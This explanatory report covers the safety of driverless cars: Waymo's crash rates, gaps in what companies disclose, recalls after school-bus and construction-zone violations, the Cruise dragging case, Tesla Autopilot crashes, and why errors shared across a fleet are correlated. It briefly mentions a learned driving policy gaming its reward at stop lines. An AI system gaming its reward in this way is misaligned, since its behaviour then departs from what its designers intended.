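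Waymo has now driven further than either distance, but it does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes. The company says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result, and it combines deaths with serious injuries. Its published percentages imply about three crashes involving death or serious injury up to June 2026, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix, compared with about 58 for human drivers. The total can still rise, because Waymo leaves out a case until it has the police report.

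If none of the three crashes was fatal, Waymo's rate of fatal crashes is at most 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is half the human rate. If all three were fatal, the confidence interval is 0.2 to 3.2, which includes the human rate. These counts cover every crash involving a Waymo car, including those another driver caused.

The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. There were three serious-injury crashes where 58 would be expected, a reduction of 85% to 99%. This makes it likely that deaths are also reduced but does not prove it, since a fleet could avoid common severe crashes and still have a rare but especially deadly kind. The data do not include the pedestrian death caused by an Uber test car striking a woman in 2018, because it happened before the reporting order and involved a different system.

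### How much of the driver is learned

Waymo says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* that it has replaced many small specialised programs with a few large learned models, which use cameras, lidar, radar and detailed maps. A vision-language model, which relates images to text, helps with unusual scenes such as a police officer directing traffic, but it is too slow to control the car directly.

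In Waymo's cars, a separate onboard layer checks every path that the driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can stop the car from following it. This layer works like the safety filters that researchers add to learned policies, but Waymo calls it "AI-based", so it is partly learned. No single network turns camera images straight into steering commands. The cars can also request information from a human agent in confusing situations.

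The crash record reflects the whole system, including its learned models, sensors, maps, checking layer and remote staff, as well as the company's choice of where to operate. Waymo gives no figures on how often the checking layer rejects a path or how many crashes this prevents. Gao and colleagues could measure the effect of their speed rule for openpilot by switching it off in simulation, but a similar test on public roads would mean switching off a safety layer in cars that carry passengers.

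Some of Waymo's advantage probably has little to do with the design of its networks. Its cars obey speed limits and have no driver who could be drunk or looking at a phone, and the same would be true of a driverless car with hand-written planning software. Waymo's crash record shows that a system with large learned parts can drive in city traffic with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have, but it cannot show how safe a learned policy would be on its own.

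The totals also combine many versions of the software. In the Institute's study, Waymo's rate fell from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but these rates are based on only 16 and 47 crashes, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A new release has no crash record, so Waymo has to judge it by simulation and other tests before it carries passengers.

### Companies that do not publish their mileage

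US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven, so crash rates cannot be calculated from the reports alone. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. IIHS counted 10 police-reportable crashes for Zoox, with and without a human driver on board. If Zoox's cars had driven 2 million miles, that would be 5 crashes per million miles, worse than human drivers, but if they had driven 20 million, it would be 0.5, better than Waymo.

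Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 50 police-reportable crashes. Its reports to California's regulators include some of its early mileage. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used about a million driverless miles for Waymo and three quarters of a million for Cruise, and found a higher crash rate for Cruise. With so few miles, the comparison is weak evidence about severe crashes.

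The Institute's tables do not list Tesla or Baidu separately. Crash figures for Tesla's supervised driving software would not be comparable with Waymo's, because a human driver can step in before a crash. The US reporting order does not cover Baidu's robotaxis in China.

Jang compares the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage data. Between 2021 and 2024, the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, depending on which crashes he included. For single-vehicle crashes, the share was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large. A language model classified the crashes by type, but its classifications agreed with the structured federal data in only 74% of cases, and those data could not confirm its classification of turning crashes.

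The share of each crash type does not show how often a fleet crashes, because doubling the crashes of every type would leave the shares unchanged. Waymo also dominates the data, so a result for "driverless cars" may mostly describe one company. Cruise recorded its driverless cars as having a remote operator, while Waymo recorded no operator. Selecting only the reports with no operator would give 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company.

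Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every company to report its miles by month and location, with separate totals for driverless and supervised driving. They also ask for standard descriptions of damage and injuries, so researchers can calculate crash rates without reading thousands of accounts.

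## Crash investigations and recalls

The best sources on why crashes still happen are the case documents of two US agencies, since a fleet's crash rate doesn't explain them. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, investigates possible defects and can demand a recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for the probable cause of a crash and makes recommendations, but cannot order changes. A software recall for driverless cars is mostly a public notice. Waymo, for instance, owns all its cars and has often updated them before it files the recall report, which is the company's own account of what went wrong.

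### Stopped school buses

Drivers in the US must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of such a bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove down its whole left side. It passed close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

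Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release of 20 August that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. The cars already had a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that, after the release, a car that had recognised a school bus and begun to stop could, while waiting, wrongly conclude that it was in the way and drive on to clear the road. This failure came from a conflict between two intended behaviours, unlike the reward hacking at the stop lines in Tartu.

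Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed an update that makes its vehicles prioritize remaining stopped for a bus over moving out of the bus's way. The recall, filed on 10 December, covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The violations continued, and the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 by early December. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five of them came after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure the district about its updates, although some cars did not yet have the new software then. In one case, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* puts the count at 24 by mid-January.

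NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one of the later cases, which had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. It then sent Waymo's remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November update could not have prevented this, because the car moved in response to the agent's wrong answer and not to clear the way for the bus.

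Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop. Waymo has said that its cars do better than people around school buses. The safety researcher Philip Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, replies that the available data suggest the cars are perhaps ten times worse. One stop is too little evidence to decide between these claims, but it shows that the rate at which human drivers pass stopped school buses is not close to zero.

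On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents the agency had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when every car had the software update. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

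Without the total number of incidents and their dates, outsiders cannot tell whether the violations became less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix, and roughly 36 weeks of school followed before the query. If 60 of 100 incidents came after the fix, the rate would still have fallen from 4.4 a week to 1.7. If NHTSA stopped counting well before November 2026, the drop would be smaller or absent. In either case, violations continued after the fix. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, but a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

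### Two cars and one towed pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. The tow truck drove straight along the shared turn lane in the middle of the road, but the pickup stuck out at an angle into the next lane. A Waymo car coming up from behind in that lane hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

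Both contacts happened at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt. The cars had detected the pickup but predicted its movement wrongly. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) blames the persistent mismatch between the directions the pickup and the tow truck were facing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) adds that the pickup's rearmost axle was steered well to one side, so the pickup never lined up behind the truck. Wrong predictions can cause the safety filter CLRE to fail in the same way.

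The second Waymo car repeated the error because it met nearly the same situation and ran the same software, which had not changed after the first contact. Two human drivers in a row might also have misjudged the pickup, but their errors would have been independent.

Waymo began installing a fix nine days later and had updated all 444 affected vehicles by 12 January 2024. It filed the recall in February and reported no further contacts of this kind. The lack of further contacts is weak evidence that the fix worked, because according to Waymo's analysis its cars hardly ever meet a vehicle towed like this. Replaying the two encounters in simulation would be a better test. Waymo says it tested the update rigorously but does not describe how.

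### A child in a school zone

NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes a collision in Santa Monica, California, on the morning of 23 January 2026. A Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school and was empty when it turned into a side street where five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last car in the queue and ran across the road from behind a large SUV. The Waymo car, travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked but hit her near its right headlight. She reported minor injuries.

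Waymo says the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo estimates from its model that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy of one at 6 mph, so if the model is right, the faster reaction made the impact much less severe.

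Koopman objects that the comparison begins too late. The model starts when the child becomes visible and takes the car's speed at that moment as given. A careful driver, Koopman argues, would have noticed the school, the children and the waiting cars, and slowed down before anyone ran out. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) also quotes Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA safety adviser, who wants Waymo to release the video.

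Waymo's own figures show how much the approach speed mattered. A car that brakes at a constant rate *b* over a distance *d* slows from $v_0$ to

$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v_0^2 - 2bd}$$

Braking from 17 to 6 mph reduced the square of the car's speed by 17² − 6² = 253. The same braking over the same distance would have stopped any car that started below √253, or 15.9 mph, before it reached the girl. A slower car would also have covered less ground before the brakes took hold. This estimate is rough, because the speeds are approximate and she might have been in a slightly different place, but a car at 15 mph would probably not have hit her.

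The car was already well below the 25 mph speed limit, but a zone with a 15 mph limit had ended only about 40 feet (12 m) before the point of impact. NHTSA is therefore examining whether the car exercised appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time, as well as the legal limit (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The NTSB had not determined a probable cause as of its March 2026 account, and Waymo's post does not mention any change to the software.

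After the impact, the car stopped almost at once and stayed where it was. A remote agent called the emergency services and later directed it to the kerb.

### Cruise and the second movement

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

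Cruise commissioned the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent reported in January 2024 that the car's software had misclassified the impact as a collision from the side. The car was supposed to clear the lane after a minor side collision, so it pulled over. One of its cameras showed the woman's legs throughout, but the system did not keep track of her. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on.

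Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 and changed the software so that a car would remain stopped after a crash like this one. The company estimated that without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 to 100 million miles. No road data show whether the change worked, because Cruise had already stopped driverless operation and never resumed it.

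Most methods for training and testing learned policies could not have revealed this fault. A collision penalty applies on contact, and in some simulators, such as the one used for MindDrive, the run then ends. The tests do not cover what a car should do when a person is underneath it. The event also counts as a single collision in crash statistics, although a human driver caused the first impact and the Cruise car's second movement made the injuries worse.

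Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA did not mention that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission. If the omission had not been discovered, researchers who classify crashes from such reports, as Teoh and colleagues did, would have misunderstood what happened.

### Tesla and the supervising driver

Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving software steer and brake, but in customers' cars the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. When a car crashes while using this software, both the system and the driver have failed to prevent it.

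The NTSB investigated one of the best-documented crashes, which happened in Mountain View, California, in March 2018. A Tesla Model X on Autopilot drifted out of its lane into the paved wedge between the motorway and a left-hand exit. With no car ahead any more, the cruise control accelerated the car from 62 to 71 mph, towards the 75 mph the driver had set. Autopilot gave no collision warning and did not brake. The car hit the end of a concrete barrier, and the driver died. His hands were not on the wheel in the last six seconds before the crash, and he was probably playing a game on his phone.

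The Board attributed the steering error to the limits of Tesla's vision software, and said the driver did not respond because he was distracted and relied too much on Autopilot. It also criticised the car's poor monitoring of his attention, and all three failures were necessary for the crash to happen.

NHTSA later reviewed 956 reported crashes in which Autopilot may have been in use. In many of the crashes it could analyse, an attentive driver would have had time to react. Tesla's recall of about two million cars in December 2023 therefore added driver warnings and checks, and was not meant to make Autopilot better at avoiding obstacles. In April 2024, after 20 crashes in cars that had received the update, NHTSA opened a recall query. One concern was that drivers could easily reverse part of the remedy. NHTSA later opened a recall query for Waymo as well.

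In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving after 58 reports of traffic violations, including cars that ran red lights. This investigation is more relevant to learned driving than earlier ones because recent versions of Full Self-Driving use neural networks for much more of the driving task. The agency still has to distinguish what the software did from what the driver had time to prevent.

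### The blank line in the recall form

NHTSA's recall form has a field for the cause of the defect. Waymo left it empty in the school bus recall and two later ones, and entered "not reported" in the towed pickup recall. Other parts of the forms identify which function failed, such as prediction, but not whether it was a neural network, a hand-written rule or a combination.

These documents do not show whether more training data would have prevented any of the failures. The failure with the towed pickup plausibly came from a learned prediction model, since Waymo uses large learned models and such a sight must be rare in its recordings, but it could also have come from a rule about how towed vehicles move. In the school bus case, the new prediction method may well be learned, while the priority for not blocking buses could be a fixed rule. Cruise's car misjudged an impact and then followed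 a programmed response.

Case documents are also a poor basis for estimating how often something happens. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film passing cars, so a violation there is far more likely to be discovered than one involving a bus without cameras. The counts also differ by source. The Austin district counted 24 violations by mid-January, Waymo's recall report mentions a total of 12 citations, and NHTSA's query lists eight citations from Austin. NHTSA had a single media report when it opened its first school bus investigation. It reasonably inferred that earlier incidents were likely because Waymo was driving two million miles a week, but that inference doesn't show how many there were.

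### One error in thousands of cars

The clearest example of a shared error occurred on motorways in spring 2026. On 19 April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones five times, following one such incident on 11 April. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had taken measures against this. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where crews were working. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards.

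A single event can also lead to a recall of the whole fleet. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed but kept driving. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers every driverless Waymo vehicle because all of them might have done the same.

| Error | Events described in the recall report | Vehicles | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|---|
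| Towed pickup | 2 contacts, minutes apart | 444 | Update within 32 days of the contacts |
| Stopped school bus | 12 citations | 3,067 | Update within 8 weeks of the first known event |
| Flooded road | 1 | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive, from the same day |
| Motorway construction zone | 13, on three days | 3,871 | Motorway restrictions, then an update in June 2026 |

Human mistakes are mostly independent. Suppose 1,000 drivers each meet an unusual road layout, and each has a 1% chance of getting it wrong. About ten will, and more than twenty almost never. Now suppose that 1,000 cars share a policy, and there is a 1% chance that its latest version cannot handle the layout. The expected number of mistakes is still ten, but the outcome is either none or a thousand. For *n* encounters with an error probability *p*, the variance of the number of errors is

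$$np(1-p)\,\big[1+(n-1)\rho\big]$$

where *ρ* is the correlation between any two encounters. In this example, the standard deviation is 3 with no correlation, 32 with a correlation of 0.1 and 99 with a correlation of 1.

Errors across a real fleet are only partly correlated, because some cars will approach from a slightly different angle or see more. Human drivers' errors are partly correlated too, because many drivers make the same mistake on the same morning in fog or on ice.

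Shared errors also make the crash statistics less certain. The confidence interval for Waymo's 64 police-reportable crashes assumes that they were independent. If they had all come in pairs, like the two contacts with the pickup, the interval would be about 40% wider, but Waymo's lead over human drivers would still hold. The greater worry is a rare situation that the fleet has not yet met, or a new release that introduces a fault, as the August 2025 release did, because data from past miles would not reflect either.

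The same uniformity makes repairs fast. In 12 days, Waymo changed how 3,067 cars behave around school buses, which is less time than it would take to retrain as many human drivers. But a fast update can still be inadequate, as the first set of measures for construction zones was.

Cars from the same fleet can also block or hit each other. On 6 December 2025, two Waymo cars touched on a dead-end street in San Francisco, and a third, coming the other way, stopped in front of them. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) reports that residents could not get out. KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds* reports that Waymo confirmed "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn. Real cars running the same software do occasionally collide with each other, but one minor collision doesn't show how often. InsideEVs'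 *Five Waymo Robotaxis Blocked SF Traffic Because Of Heavy Fog* describes an earlier morning when five Waymo cars blocked a residential street.

Two weeks after the scrape, on 20 December, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco and led to a far larger blockage. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that a surge of requests created a backlog, which left some cars waiting in traffic. Hundreds of cars pausing at once can close a road, even if each pause is a sensible precaution. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that stalled robotaxis could block emergency routes after an earthquake or during a fire.

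Some of the stalled cars were blocking other robotaxis. According to an analysis from Stanford CIS, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the cars and their remote staff treat each vehicle as independent.
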